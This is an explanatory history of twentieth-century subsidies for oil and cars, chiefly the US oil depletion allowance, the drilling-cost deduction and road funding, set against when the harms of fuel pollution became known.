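# Public subsidies for cars and fossil fuels adopted before their harms were understood

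## What was subsidised and what harm was later found

During the twentieth century, governments in many countries subsidised oil, coal and cars. They gave oil producers tax breaks, built roads with public money and, in some places, sold fuel for less than it cost to supply. They did so mostly for ordinary reasons, such as jobs, defence and cheap transport. Over the same decades, scientists and doctors found that burning so much fuel harmed people's lungs, children's brains and the climate.

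Governments introduced much of this support before researchers had finished studying the harms, and some of it before they had started. Governments may have subsidised damage they could not have foreseen, or they may have had fair warning and subsidised it anyway. Comparing the date of a subsidy with the date of a finding is not enough to decide which, because the answer depends on what counts as a subsidy, which harm is at issue and what counts as knowing about it.

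### What counts as a subsidy

A subsidy is public support that makes an activity cheaper or more profitable. The simplest kind is cash, as when a government pays part of a household's heating bill. Tax relief has the same effect but is harder to see. If an oil company pays tax at 30 per cent and a special rule lets it deduct an extra $100 from its taxable income, the company keeps $30 that the treasury would otherwise have collected. Economists call this lost revenue a tax expenditure.

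Public infrastructure can also be a subsidy, as when a town builds a road from general taxes and lets drivers use it free. Cheap fuel can be one too. If a state oil company sells petrol at home for 50 cents a litre when foreign buyers would pay 85, each motorist gains 35 cents a litre. No payment appears in the budget, because the company just earns less. But as Segerson, Polasky and colleagues (2024) point out in *A cautious approach to subsidies for environmental sustainability*, forgone revenue leads to higher taxes, more debt or less money for other things, just as direct spending does.

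Trade law has a narrower definition. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a subsidy normally requires a financial contribution from a government and a benefit to the recipient. Grants, loan guarantees and uncollected taxes all qualify, as do goods and services other than "general infrastructure", which would include most public roads. The agreement's restrictions also apply only to subsidies that favour particular enterprises or industries. These limits suit a treaty about competition between exporters, but they are a poor fit for the history of the car, because free roads may have done more to encourage driving than any grant to a carmaker.

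### Explicit and implicit subsidies

Published totals for fossil fuel subsidies differ by a factor of nearly ten, depending on whether they include externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes the problem as prices that leave out part of the cost. For example, the price a driver pays for petrol does not cover the cost of a neighbour's asthma.

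The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counts two kinds of fuel subsidy separately. Explicit subsidies keep the price of a fuel below the cost of supplying it. Implicit subsidies are mainly the untaxed damage that fuel use does to third parties. *Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025) estimates that explicit subsidies totalled $725 billion in 2024 and implicit subsidies $6.7 trillion.

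The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single litre of petrol. In most of the countries that Black and colleagues compare, supply costs 80 to 90 cents. Climate damage adds about 20 cents and local air pollution often 10 or less, while congestion and accidents vary a great deal between countries. If supply costs 85 cents, air pollution adds 10, and congestion and accidents together add 30, the damage comes to 60 cents and the price that would cover everything is $1.45, leaving aside general consumption tax. A country that sells petrol at 60 cents then gives an explicit subsidy of 25 cents and an implicit one of 60. A country that taxes petrol and sells it at $1.15 gives no explicit subsidy but an implicit one of 30 cents. Multiplying by the litres sold gives the national totals.

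Coal adds little to the explicit subsidy figure because few governments sell it below its supply cost. But its climate damage alone, at the IMF's value of $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide, equals 50 to 370 per cent of its supply cost. In 21 of the 25 countries that Black and colleagues examine, coal sells for less than half the price that would cover its full cost. Petrol sells below its full cost in all 25 countries, but below its supply cost in only four.

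Even explicit support has no single total. The OECD's *Government support for fossil fuels remains high despite a 10% decline* (2025) gives $916 billion for 2024, using data that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiled with the International Energy Agency. Part of the difference is due to method. An inventory of support measures compares what people pay with what they would pay under the normal tax rules, so a reduced tax rate on heating fuel counts as support. The IMF compares the retail price with the supply cost, so the same reduced rate counts only if it pushes the price below that cost, which rarely happens. Under the inventory method, the measured subsidy also shrinks if a government cuts the normal tax rate, even if the reduced rate stays the same. *Fossil Fuel Subsidies Explained*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), treats the databases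 as complementary, which seems right as long as nobody compares figures from different databases.

The implicit figure depends much more on assumptions. Calculating it requires putting a money value on a death, and the IMF's values rise with national income. Coal pollution is therefore valued at only $3 to $6 per gigajoule of energy in India, where emissions are high and many people breathe them, but at $6 to $8 in the much cleaner United States. Black and colleagues say that readers who dislike the term "implicit subsidy" can call it underpriced environmental cost instead.

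For a historian, the more basic difference is that a legislature votes for an explicit subsidy on a particular day, whereas an implicit subsidy is the absence of a tax. Nobody can calculate the size of an implicit subsidy until somebody has found and measured the damage. Helbling traces the idea of such a tax to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters in proportion to the harm they do to others. For most pollutants, however, economists had not yet measured the harm.

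### The pollutants

Smoke, the pollutant everyone could see, contains airborne particles called particulate matter. PM10 particles are under 10 micrometres across, and PM2.5 particles are under 2.5. The finest enter the lungs and bloodstream and raise the risk of heart disease, stroke and lung cancer. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that outdoor particulate pollution, much of it from fossil fuels, caused 4.2 million early deaths in 2019. The WHO's *Ambient (outdoor) air pollution* (2024) attributes 68 per cent of those deaths to heart disease and stroke, far more than to lung diseases.

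Sulphur dioxide is a gas that comes mostly from power stations and factories that burn coal and oil. It makes breathing difficult, particularly for children with asthma. It also turns into fine particles and contributes to acid rain, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Sulfur Dioxide Basics*.

Lead got into city air through tetraethyl lead, a compound that refiners added to petrol from the 1920s to stop engine knock. Lead permanently damages children's brains, lowering their intelligence and attention span, and in adults it raises blood pressure and harms the heart and kidneys. The WHO's *Lead poisoning* (2026) reports that researchers have found no safe level of exposure. Where drivers still used leaded petrol at the start of this century, about 90 per cent of the lead in the environment came from vehicles, according to *Lead, unsafe at any level*, a 2002 news feature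 in the WHO's *Bulletin*.

Nitrogen oxides form when engines and power plants burn fuel. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways, aggravates asthma and may help cause it, according to the EPA's *Basic Information about NO2*. In sunlight, nitrogen oxides also react with vapours from petrol and solvents to make ozone, which the EPA calls the main ingredient of smog. Breathing ozone is most harmful to children, the elderly and people with lung disease, according to the EPA's *Ozone Pollution*. Cars do not emit ozone directly, so tests of exhaust alone would not have detected it.

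Carbon dioxide does damage by trapping heat and warming the planet, and a tonne of it does the same damage wherever it comes from. The harm from the other pollutants depends on who lives nearby, so a doctor might notice it in a hospital ward. Doctors could not have noticed carbon dioxide's harm that way, because the gas is harmless to breathe at the levels in outdoor air.

### What it means to say that a harm was known

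The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of histories of hazards such as asbestos, distinguishes three levels of knowledge people can have before a harm is proven. Under risk, they know the possible harms and their odds. Under uncertainty, they know the possible harms but not the odds. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of the harm.

The agency dates these conditions. Its example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, before 1974, when chemists first proposed that such compounds could destroy the ozone layer. Asbestos is harder to place because warnings about its dust go back to 1898, but the agency counts mesothelioma, a cancer that the dust causes, as a case of ignorance until 1959. Knowledge of car exhaust was similarly uneven. In a given year, engineers might understand one of its poisons well,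 argue about another and not know that a third was harmful.

Quick, obvious injuries often come to light long before slow ones. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the same European Environment Agency volume, describes this pattern for sulphur dioxide, benzene and asbestos, sometimes with decades between the discoveries. Chlorofluorocarbons were an exception, as they gave no early sign of trouble. The pattern makes the charge that people knew lead was poisonous weaker than it sounds, if they knew it gave factory workers convulsions but not that it could take a few points of IQ from millions of children.

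A finding can be "known" in at least three senses. It may have been published, perhaps without any official reading it. It may have reached the agency responsible for the decision. Or that agency may have accepted it as grounds for action.

Published information may not reach the responsible agency. The European Environment Agency uses the term "institutional ignorance" for cases where information exists somewhere in society but the people making the decision do not have it. Better communication can fix this. "Societal ignorance", where nobody has the information, calls for research and for keeping several technologies in use, so that an unexpected problem with one of them does less damage.

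An agency may also know of a finding but decline to act because it wants stronger proof. The proof required can vary even within a single statute. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law let regulators restrict a substance on scientific suspicion of risk, but required manufacturers to show safety beyond reasonable doubt. Scientists conventionally accept an effect only if chance would produce it less than one time in 20, or one in 100. This guards against false alarms, but it also means a small study can easily miss a real harm, and officials may then take the lack of evidence as evidence of safety. The European Environment Agency regards the choice of standard as a political decision, because it determines who bears the consequences if the decision is wrong. In a second volume, published in 2013, the agency proposed "criteria for action" to be used alongside scientists' criteria for establishing a cause.

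### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who cite these subsidies as a warning usually mean that the subsidies were adopted before their harms were understood, that they increased those harms, and that a different choice would have been reasonable at the time.

The evidence for whether a subsidy came before knowledge of its harm is in archives and scientific journals. The answer can depend on what "known" means and on the date of the decision. A tax rule that Congress passed in 1926 and left in place in 1966 involves two decisions, made with very different information.

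A subsidy increased the harm only if there would have been less harm without it. Segerson and colleagues cite research finding that 70 per cent of US federal tax credits for electric cars went to households that would have bought one anyway. Similarly, a tax break on an oil well that the company would have drilled in any case costs the treasury money but adds no pollution. A subsidy that lowers the price of fuel does add some, because people then burn more of it, but the amount may be modest. In the IMF's model, ending today's explicit subsidies would leave carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 only 6 per cent lower than otherwise, whereas also charging the full cost of the damage would cut them by 46 per cent. These percentages describe the present and cannot simply be applied to the 1920s, but they do show that a large subsidy does not necessarily have a large effect.

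To show that a different choice was reasonable at the time, one must identify an alternative that officials could have seen and give a fair account of the subsidy's benefits. The European Environment Agency, which favours precaution, accepts that too much of it also does harm by reducing innovation and research. Segerson and colleagues argue that the long-term effects of subsidies are hard to foresee and that the people who benefit will fight to keep them. The result is lock-in, where a policy or technology is hard to abandon because of the investments, habits and interests that have grown up around it. They recommend setting an end date at the start, which a legislature could do instead of refusing the subsidy, without knowing anything about the harm to come.

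The first calculation of global warming came before all the main American subsidies, though it was far from being grounds for policy. The tax breaks for oil came decades before chemists explained smog, while the Interstate highways came four years after that explanation.

| Period | Public support | Findings about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 1916: US oil producers may deduct intangible drilling costs (those with no salvage value, such as wages and fuel) at once; Congress begins regular federal aid for roads | 1896: Svante Arrhenius calculates how far extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth |
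| 1920s to 1940s | 1926: Congress introduces percentage depletion, which lets oil producers deduct 27.5 per cent of a well's gross income whatever they invested in it | 1925: doctors warn a US government conference about lead in car exhaust; 1938: Guy Callendar links a measured rise in temperature to fuel burning |
| 1950s | 1956: Congress funds the Interstate highways | 1952: Arie Haagen-Smit publishes the chemistry that turns exhaust into ozone; a December smog kills thousands in London; 1958: Charles Keeling begins continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in Hawaii |
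| 1960s to 1990s | 1969: Congress cuts the depletion rate for oil to 22 per cent; 1975: it ends the allowance for the largest oil companies | 1965: scientific advisers warn President Johnson about carbon dioxide; 1979: Herbert Needleman links lead in children's teeth to lower IQ scores; 1993: a study of six US cities links fine particles to earlier death |

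## Tax law and the subsidy to American oil

The two oldest American tax breaks for oil are the immediate deduction of intangible drilling costs and percentage depletion. Both grew out of the problem of deciding how much of the money from selling oil is profit. An oil company spends heavily on mineral rights, geological surveys, pumps, tanks and drilling crews before it sells anything. Ordinary accounting would spread those costs over the years in which the oil comes out of the ground. *Tax Reform* (Lucke 1985), a staff paper for the Congressional Budget Office, explains that both tax breaks count as subsidies because they are more generous than that.

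### Deducting the cost of drilling

Much of the cost of an oil well goes on wages, fuel, repairs and haulage, which a company cannot resell if it abandons the well. The tax break lets the company deduct these costs at once, instead of treating them as an investment and deducting them over the life of the well. Suppose a company spends $1 million this way on a well that will produce steadily for ten years. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, deducting the full amount at once saves it $500,000 in the first year, while deducting $100,000 a year would save it $50,000 a year for ten years. The total is the same, but having the money early is worth about $95,000 at 5 per cent interest. Cone, Brenchley and colleagues (1978), in *An Analysis of Federal Incentives Used to Stimulate Energy Production*, liken this to a tax-free loan from the government. A company that drills new wells every year can keep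 renewing the loan.

According to Fiekowsky's Treasury paper *Issues in the Taxation of Petroleum and Natural Gas Income* (1976), oil companies could immediately deduct about 70 per cent of their spending on exploration and development. About 40 per cent of the spending went on dry holes, which the tax office treated as losses, and another 30 per cent on drilling productive wells. Fiekowsky thought the immediate deduction for productive wells indefensible, since such a well is plainly an asset. The Treasury seems to have reasoned that the labour had produced only a hole, which is not tangible. Yet companies had to spread the cost of their geological surveys over the life of the field, so the tax rules favoured drilling over surveying.

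Histories date this tax break to 1913, 1916 or 1918, because it began with Treasury regulations rather than an act of Congress. *Timeline History of Natural Gas and Oil Tax Provisions*, from IPAA, a trade association of oil producers, lists the drilling costs as "considered deductible" from 1913, the first year of the modern income tax. *Oil and Gas Tax Subsidies* (Lazzari 2007), a report by Congress's research service, gives 1916, the date of the revenue act under which the Treasury wrote the rule. The regulations let operators choose whether to deduct drilling wages, fuel and haulage at once or treat them as investment. The Senate Finance Committee's *Recognition and Approval of Certain Treasury Regulations Relating to Optional Deductions* (June 1945) described these regulations as more than 28 years old, so the Treasury must have issued the first of them between September 1916 and June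 1917. Cone and colleagues use 1918, which fits the date of the next major revenue act. The Treasury repeated the option in its regulations under that act, as Circuit Judge Moorman noted in a dispute over a 1919 tax return.

Officials started the subsidy while settling how to do the accounts, and Congress endorsed it only later. In 1942 the Treasury asked Congress to end the deduction, but Congress refused. When a court case cast doubt on the regulations in 1945, the tax committees of both houses backed a resolution declaring them valid. Congress also gave the deduction its own clause in the 1954 tax code, which Judge Goffe of the Tax Court applied to offshore wells in *Standard Oil Co. v. Commissioner*.

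### From discovery value to a fixed percentage

Depletion deductions let a company recover its investment in an oil field, much as depreciation does for a machine. In Fiekowsky's simplest example, a company spends $20 million to find and develop a field of 10 million barrels, or $2 a barrel. If it sells the oil at $5 a barrel and pays $1 to pump it, deducting the $2 of investment leaves a profit of $2 a barrel. Under this method, called cost depletion, the deductions stop when the company has recovered what it spent.

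Congress had a sensible reason for its first departure from the rule that owners deduct what their oil field cost. The income tax began on 1 March 1913, and some companies had found their oil before then. If a field that cost $20 million was worth $40 million on that date, the owner had made the $20 million gain before the tax existed. The 1916 act therefore let these owners deduct the 1913 value instead of the cost. Fiekowsky considers this correct.

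In 1918 Congress extended the idea to oil that companies found after the tax began, letting them deduct the field's market value at the time of discovery. In the example, the company would deduct $40 million for a field that had cost it $20 million. It would already have deducted $14 million of its drilling and exploration costs, and could deduct another $2 million for equipment. Its deductions would total $56 million, though the field earns only $40 million after pumping costs. The company could set the $16 million paper loss against profits from its other fields or businesses, an arrangement Fiekowsky calls the first tax shelter.

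Starkman (2011), in an accountant's history titled *The Debate Over Oil and Mineral Taxes*, writes that railway and gaslight companies went into oil to use the tax losses. Congress responded in 1921 by limiting the deduction based on discovery value to the net income from the property. In 1924 it lowered the limit to half of that income, but it kept the deduction.

Discovery value was also hard to calculate. A tax inspector and a company had to agree on how much oil lay underground, what it would sell for in future and how far to discount income that was years away. The discount rate alone could more than double the valuation, since $1 million received in ten years is worth about $614,000 today at 5 per cent but only about $247,000 at 15 per cent. Starkman reports that the tax office accepted a 5 per cent rate from Gulf Oil, although oil investors typically expected at least 15. The higher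 valuation gave Gulf larger deductions and a refund of past taxes.

Andrew Mellon, Gulf's principal owner, became Treasury Secretary in March 1921. Gulf had filed its amended returns in February, and the tax office approved the refund nine days later, though large refunds normally took a year or two. The accountant George May offered a more innocent explanation for the low rate. State assessors in Michigan and Minnesota had used similar rates to tax mines, and it was hard to tell an owner that his mine was worth less for a deduction than for a tax.

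James Couzens, a senator from Michigan who had made his fortune at Ford, led an investigation of the tax office from 1924. His Senate Select Committee on Investigation of the Bureau of Internal Revenue (1925) devoted hearings to the discovery values of a single Gulf subsidiary, the Gypsy Oil Company. In its report, the committee called Gulf's allowances unfair "even" to the rest of the oil industry. Meanwhile, the tax office told Couzens that he owed more than $10 million, and many people suspected Mellon of retaliating, according to Government Executive (1998). In 1926 Congress set up a joint committee to oversee the tax system.

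In the same year Congress replaced discovery value with percentage depletion. The reasoning was that oil in the ground is worth, on average, some fraction of its selling price, which is easy to look up. According to *Depletion* (1951), a paper by the staffs of the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation and the Treasury, the Senate Finance Committee proposed a deduction of 25 per cent of gross income. Senators suggested rates of up to 40 per cent and settled on 30, and negotiators from the two houses then cut the rate to 27.5. Starkman writes that the House asked for 25 per cent and the Senate for 30, but a speech he quotes also attributes the 25 per cent to the Senate Finance Committee. On either account the final figure was a compromise, and *Depletion* describes it as hardly scientific.

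### How percentage depletion works

The 1926 act, as Circuit Judge Davis quoted it in a later case, let the owner of an oil or gas well deduct 27.5 per cent of the gross income from the property each year. The deduction could not exceed half of the property's net income, calculated before depletion. If cost depletion would give a larger deduction, the owner could take that instead.

If a property cost $100,000 and brings in $200,000 a year, the annual deduction is 27.5 per cent of $200,000, or $55,000. The cap does not reduce this deduction as long as net income is at least $110,000, which means running costs of no more than $90,000. The table compares the cumulative deduction with cost depletion, assuming the field produces steadily for ten years and then runs dry.

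| End of year | Total deducted, cost depletion | Total deducted, percentage depletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $110,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $275,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $550,000 |

During the second year, the total deductions exceed the whole investment, and the owner can keep taking deductions until the oil runs out. If the price of oil doubles, the deduction also doubles, up to the cap, even though the owner has invested nothing more.

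A producer could also combine the two tax breaks. Suppose $70,000 of the original $100,000 was drilling cost, which the owner deducted the year before production began. The owner could still deduct $55,000 a year in percentage depletion, which depended only on sales. Over the life of the field, the owner would deduct $620,000 on a $100,000 investment. The Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation called this a double deduction. It described a couple with oil income of about $20 million in 1949 and more than $7 million left after ordinary expenses. They deducted roughly half of the $7 million as percentage depletion and the rest as drilling costs on new wells, so they paid no income tax.

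Across the whole industry, by the same paper's count, oil and gas producers in 1947 deducted 16 times what cost depletion would have allowed. Starkman quotes a former Treasury lawyer, Randolph Paul, who put the ratio at about six. The counts may differ because companies had already deducted most of their drilling costs, which left little to deduct through cost depletion and makes the ratio look bigger. On either figure, the allowance had little to do with what producers had invested.

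Rising tax rates made the exemption more valuable, although the percentage in the law did not change in the 25 years to 1951. On average, the exemption freed about 40 per cent of an oil company's net income from tax. In the 1920s, when the corporate tax rate was 13 per cent, a shoe company with $100 of net income kept $87 after tax and an oil company with the same income kept about $92, an advantage of 6 per cent. At the 1951 rate of 47 per cent, the shoe company kept $53 and the oil company about $72, an advantage of 35 per cent.

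### Why Congress wanted it

During the First World War, the oil industry brought geologists to Washington who warned that the country had only ten years' supply of oil left. Starkman considers the 1918 rule reasonable on that premise. Congress also worried about fairness to prospectors, who might search for years and then receive all their income in a single year, taxed at rates of up to 77 per cent.

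The ten-year forecast was wrong, but war remained a justification for the tax breaks. The government's wartime petroleum office wanted 27,000 new wells in 1945. The Senate Finance Committee cited that figure in support of the drilling deduction and said legal doubt about the deduction was already holding back exploration. In 1951, during the Korean War, producers made much the same case for keeping the depletion rate.

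The most durable argument for percentage depletion was the risk of dry holes. Supporters in the 1920s contrasted oil with coal, whose owners could measure a seam and calculate its tonnage. A single prospector did face a real risk. By Fiekowsky's figures, only one exploratory well in ten or eleven struck oil or gas in territory with no earlier finds. But a dry hole produces no income, so it earns no percentage depletion. The tax break rewarded successful wells, in the hope that the larger return would draw more people into the search.

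Large companies faced much less risk because they drilled so many wells. In 1948 the 30 largest, which produced 54 per cent of the country's crude oil, drilled 11,375 wells, an average of 379 each, and 80 per cent were successful. With that many wells, a company could count on its gains to cover its losses, as the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation argued. The success rate does not show that exploration had become safe, because most of these wells must have been in or near known fields.

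Supporters also wanted to help the owners of small wells that barely covered their pumping costs, but the cap made this difficult. If a well produced $10,000 of oil and cost $9,000 to run, its net income was $1,000, so its owner could deduct $500 instead of $2,750. Owners of wells with healthy profits received the biggest benefit per barrel.

Percentage depletion clearly achieved only one of its aims, which was ease of administration. It ended a growing backlog of disputes because nobody had to estimate reserves or future prices any more. But simplicity did not require a rate of 27.5 per cent, or a deduction that continued after the owner had recovered the investment.

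### What the tax staff objected to

Within months of the 1926 change, the staff of Congress's new Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation called the percentage "arbitrary" and said that Congress had acted on "insufficient data". They wrote this in a note to a study of the change, which Earth Track's *Joint Committee on Taxation was already flagging oil and gas subsidies* reproduces. To get better data, the committee collected financial statistics from 117 oil companies (Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation, 1926). Its staff then gathered data on income, taxes and depletion in mining, oil and gas for 1916 to 1926 in the committee's *Preliminary Report on Depletion* (1929).

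These early criticisms were about revenue and fairness, not about how burning oil affected the air. The Couzens committee had made the same complaints, and Time's *Couzens' Committee* summed up its evidence as $5 million of lost tax in one case and $25,000 in another. In 1937 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau called the depletion rules "sheer gifts".

Officials could see that the subsidy was badly designed without knowing about smog or climate change, and by 1951 they had a detailed alternative. The Treasury proposed cutting the rate from 27.5 to 15 per cent. Together with smaller changes, this would have raised about $300 million a year. When producers objected that the cut would discourage exploration, the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation offered a compromise. Companies could keep deductions up to the old level if they spent the money looking for oil in unproven areas, and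 owners of small wells could keep the old rate. Even with these concessions, the change would have raised at least two-thirds as much revenue, but Congress kept the old rate until 1969.

### How much the tax breaks cost

In the fullest long-run estimate, Cone and colleagues at the research contractor Battelle put federal support for energy production between 1918 and 1977 at $217.4 billion in 1977 dollars. Oil received $101.3 billion of this, or almost 47 per cent. Oil's share would be more than $500 billion in today's money. The US Department of Energy's solar division paid for the study to learn from past support for other fuels how it might support solar power.

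| Support for oil | Billions of 1977 dollars |
|---|---|
| Percentage depletion | 36.2 |
| Immediate deduction of drilling costs | 14.2 |
| Price rules favouring new oil | 23.9 |
| Price rules favouring small wells | 12.1 |
| Upkeep of ports and waterways | 6.0 |
| High permitted returns on pipelines | 5.2 |
| Research, surveys, tankers and administration | 3.7 |

Only half of the total is tax relief. The price rules let some producers charge more than others while the government controlled oil prices, so oil buyers bore that cost, and it isn't part of what the Treasury gave up. On the other hand, the tax figures start in 1950, although the study starts in 1918, so they miss the first 24 years of percentage depletion. Cone and colleagues also left out federal road-building because they thought it had increased demand for oil too indirectly to measure.

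The tax figures are estimates, not totals from tax returns. To estimate the tax lost through the depletion allowance, Cone and colleagues took the value of oil and gas at the well and assumed that producers could deduct an extra 19 per cent of it before 1970, after allowing for the cap and for cost depletion. At an assumed tax rate of 48 per cent, that comes to about 9 cents of lost tax for every dollar of oil and gas. For 1968 this method gives a loss of about $1.2 billion at the prices of the time, close to the Treasury's figure of $1.3 billion. For 1960 it gives about $0.8 billion, well below the $2.5 billion in another estimate they cite, which covers all minerals.

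The two tax breaks come to about 68 cents a barrel in 1977 dollars, or less than half a cent per litre, when averaged over the 73.6 billion barrels that American wells produced from 1950 to 1977.

Other versions of the Battelle totals differ slightly. *Federal incentives for energy development*, a journal article, gives the same figure for oil but a lower one for electricity, which reduces the total to $211 billion. *An Analysis of Federal Incentives Used to Stimulate Energy Consumption*, a companion study, cites an updated total of $252 billion in 1978 dollars.

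Two later estimates cover all energy since 1950 and again include regulation and government services as well as tax relief, so neither total measures the cost of the two oil tax breaks. Issues in Science and Technology's *The U.S. Energy Subsidy Scorecard* gives $644 billion up to 2003, in 2003 dollars, with 43.7 per cent of it in tax incentives. Its percentages need care, because it also gives $60.6 billion of research spending as 18.7 per cent of the total, when the correct share would be about 9 per cent. Resilience's *Federal energy incentives have chiefly benefited oil, natural gas industries* puts tax incentives at $325 billion, or 45 per cent of the total. The article uses these figures to argue that nuclear power has not prospered at the expense of wind and solar, and a high figure for oil support would help that argument.

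Government estimates for single years are narrower and easier to interpret. For fiscal year 2006, Lazzari reports a revenue loss of $1 billion from percentage depletion and $1.1 billion from the tax treatment of drilling and related costs. By then Congress had restricted percentage depletion to smaller producers and royalty owners.

Tax records and committee reports are good evidence of what Congress intended and roughly how much revenue it gave up, but they cannot show how many of the wells would have been drilled anyway or who gained in the end. Cone and colleagues cite an estimate that half the value of percentage depletion went into lower oil prices and 40 per cent into higher royalties for landowners, leaving oil companies 10 per cent as profit. That division depends on how producers and landowners respond to a tax break, and tax returns do not record this.

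## Public spending on roads and cars

The tax breaks made oil cheaper to produce, and roads encouraged people to burn more of it. Road spending was far easier to defend than percentage depletion because most voters used roads, and because cars replaced horses, which were also serious polluters.

### Horses and city health

Horses dirtied cities with manure, urine, flies and carcasses, and also caused congestion and accidents, according to Access Magazine, which covers transport research. According to the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, about 100,000 working horses in New York produced roughly 2.5 million pounds of manure a day, or a plausible 25 pounds each.

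The same article cites a commentator who in 1908 blamed horse waste for about 20,000 deaths a year in the city. This is much harder to believe, because roughly 70,000 New Yorkers died each year from all causes at the time, and horse waste would have had to cause more than a quarter of those deaths. Flies that bred in manure could spread typhoid and diarrhoea, so horse waste caused some deaths, but the 20,000 figure is only an estimate.

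The best-known horse stories have even weaker support. Many writers, including the Hoover Institution's, quote a prediction attributed to the London *Times* of 1894 that manure would bury the city's streets nine feet deep within 50 years. *Great horse manure crisis of 1894*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, traces the quotation to an article from 2004, and The Attic of Gallimaufry (2020), a personal website, also dates the story to that year. Nobody has found the original, and the newspaper disowned it in 2018. Access Magazine tells another popular story, that manure dominated the first international planning conference, in New York in 1898. *The Big Crapple*, an article from the design podcast 99% Invisible, once included both stories but dropped them because some of the details did not hold up.

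Cars reduced the nuisance of horse manure, but federal road money contributed little to this. Americans owned about 8,000 cars in 1900 and 2.3 million by 1915, a year before regular federal aid began. When Congress introduced the aid, it excluded most streets in towns of 2,500 people or more, where manure was the biggest problem.

### Federal money for farm roads

For most of the nineteenth century, American men had to work on their district's roads for a few days each year or pay instead. In 1904 this labour still made up 59 per cent of road funding, according to *The Gas Tax At 100* (2019), a history by the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank. The rest came from property taxes, bonds and state aid.

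Cyclists, farmers and motorists all campaigned for better roads, but according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, farmers wanted all-weather roads to market, while motorists and carmakers wanted hard-surfaced roads between states. Congress sided with the farmers in a 1916 law that gave the states $75 million over five years for "rural post roads", meaning country roads that the mail used or might use (U.S. Senate, *The Federal Aid Road Act*, 1916). The link with the mail mattered because the Constitution lets Congress establish post roads.

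The money came from the general Treasury. The federal government paid as much as half the cost of building a road, up to $10,000 a mile. The states had to maintain the road and could not charge tolls. Congress divided the money by land area, population and the length of mail routes, weighted equally, which favoured large, thinly populated states.

David Houston, the agriculture secretary, described how improved roads would benefit farm life. Hauling a ton of goods one mile cost about 23 cents on an ordinary country road and 13 cents on an improved one, so a farmer who took two tons to a town ten miles away would save $2. He also expected better rural schools, easier mail delivery and a better social life.

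The House passed its version of the bill by 281 votes to 81. The opponents quoted in Weingroff's *Creation of a Landmark*, a history from the federal highway agency, complained about cost, waste and the loss of federal control. Joseph Walsh of Massachusetts objected that any "little cow path" outside a city could qualify. The ban on tolls, which ruled out the most direct way of charging drivers, went into the House bill without discussion.

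The subsidy was small compared with what Americans already spent on roads. Houston put this spending at $225 million or more a year, so the first federal instalment of $5 million added about 2 per cent, and the fifth, of $25 million, would have added 11 per cent. He thought a very large grant would be "calamitous" because states might stop raising their own money.

The law probably mattered more for the highway departments it created, since each state needed one to receive its share. Johnson (2025) argues in *The Climate Crisis and the American Road* that these departments became a powerful lobby because they could speak to Congress both as experts and as representatives of the states. In 1921 Congress told them to connect their highways at state borders, and in 1922 it let them sign up for federal money without waiting for the annual budget. By 1929 they had graded and gravelled a 200,000-mile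 network.

### Making drivers pay

The states needed money to match the federal grants. They already charged drivers a registration fee, but someone who drove every day paid the same as someone who rarely drove. In February 1919 Oregon introduced the first state petrol tax, at one cent a gallon. A local newspaper had calculated that a motorist who drove 6,000 miles a year on 300 gallons would pay $3. Legislators expected the tax to raise $150,000 a year, but it brought in more than $290,000 in six months. According to Stone's *When Did Your State Adopt Its Gas Tax?*, every other state followed within a decade, with New York and Massachusetts last.

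Oregon's legislators justified the tax by pointing to the damage vehicles did to roads. Property owners kept paying too, because voters approved a property tax increase that the legislature had proposed for local roads.

As Johnson points out, revenue from the petrol tax grew with each mile of road built. A new road encouraged driving, and the extra petrol sales helped pay for the next road. City drivers paid the tax too, but the state highway departments spent most of the money in rural areas. When cities asked for a share to relieve their traffic jams, the departments replied that they first had to finish the national network.

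President Hoover signed the first federal petrol tax in 1932, during an effort to balance the budget, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Congress did not reserve the money for roads. For the next 24 years, drivers paid the federal fuel tax and the federal government helped build roads, but no law linked the tax to road spending.

### Roads as job creation

During the Depression, governments paid for roads partly because construction employed many people. In 1930 Hoover doubled federal road grants and lent the states the money to match them. Roosevelt's recovery act of June 1933 set aside $400 million for highways, about 12 per cent of the act's funding and the only part Congress reserved for a particular purpose.

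Germany subsidised both roads and cars in 1933. In February, less than two weeks after becoming chancellor, Hitler used the Berlin motor show to promise tax relief for motorists and a large road programme. A law of 10 April exempted newly registered passenger cars from the annual motor tax. This tax expenditure rewarded buying a car rather than driving one, since petrol remained heavily taxed. Registrations of new cars roughly doubled between 1932 and 1933. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because the economy was recovering from a deep slump and buyers had been putting off purchases.

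In June 1933 the German government set up a state company, under the national railway, to build the autobahns. It had built about 3,800 kilometres by the time work stopped during the war. The regime promoted the programme as a cure for unemployment, but the building sites employed at most about 125,000 people at a time, while six million Germans were out of work in January 1933. Suppliers of cement and machinery hired more people, but not enough to reduce unemployment much. The regime also cited defence, but the army continued to move mainly by rail. Congestion was hardly a reason to build, since there were so few cars on the roads, and the government was planning for traffic it hoped to create.

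### The Interstate highways

In 1938 Roosevelt proposed a national network of toll superhighways. The Bureau of Public Roads, the federal agency that ran the grant programme, objected that tolls would push drivers onto nearby free roads and worsen congestion there. In its 1939 report, the bureau instead proposed a free network twice as large, with big roads running into the cities.

According to Johnson, the planners expected these city roads to attract new traffic, and the extra petrol tax to help pay for the whole system. More driving was therefore part of the financial plan. But the planners had not worked out how to pay for construction before the traffic arrived. In 1944 Congress authorised 40,000 miles of Interstate highway but provided no special source of money.

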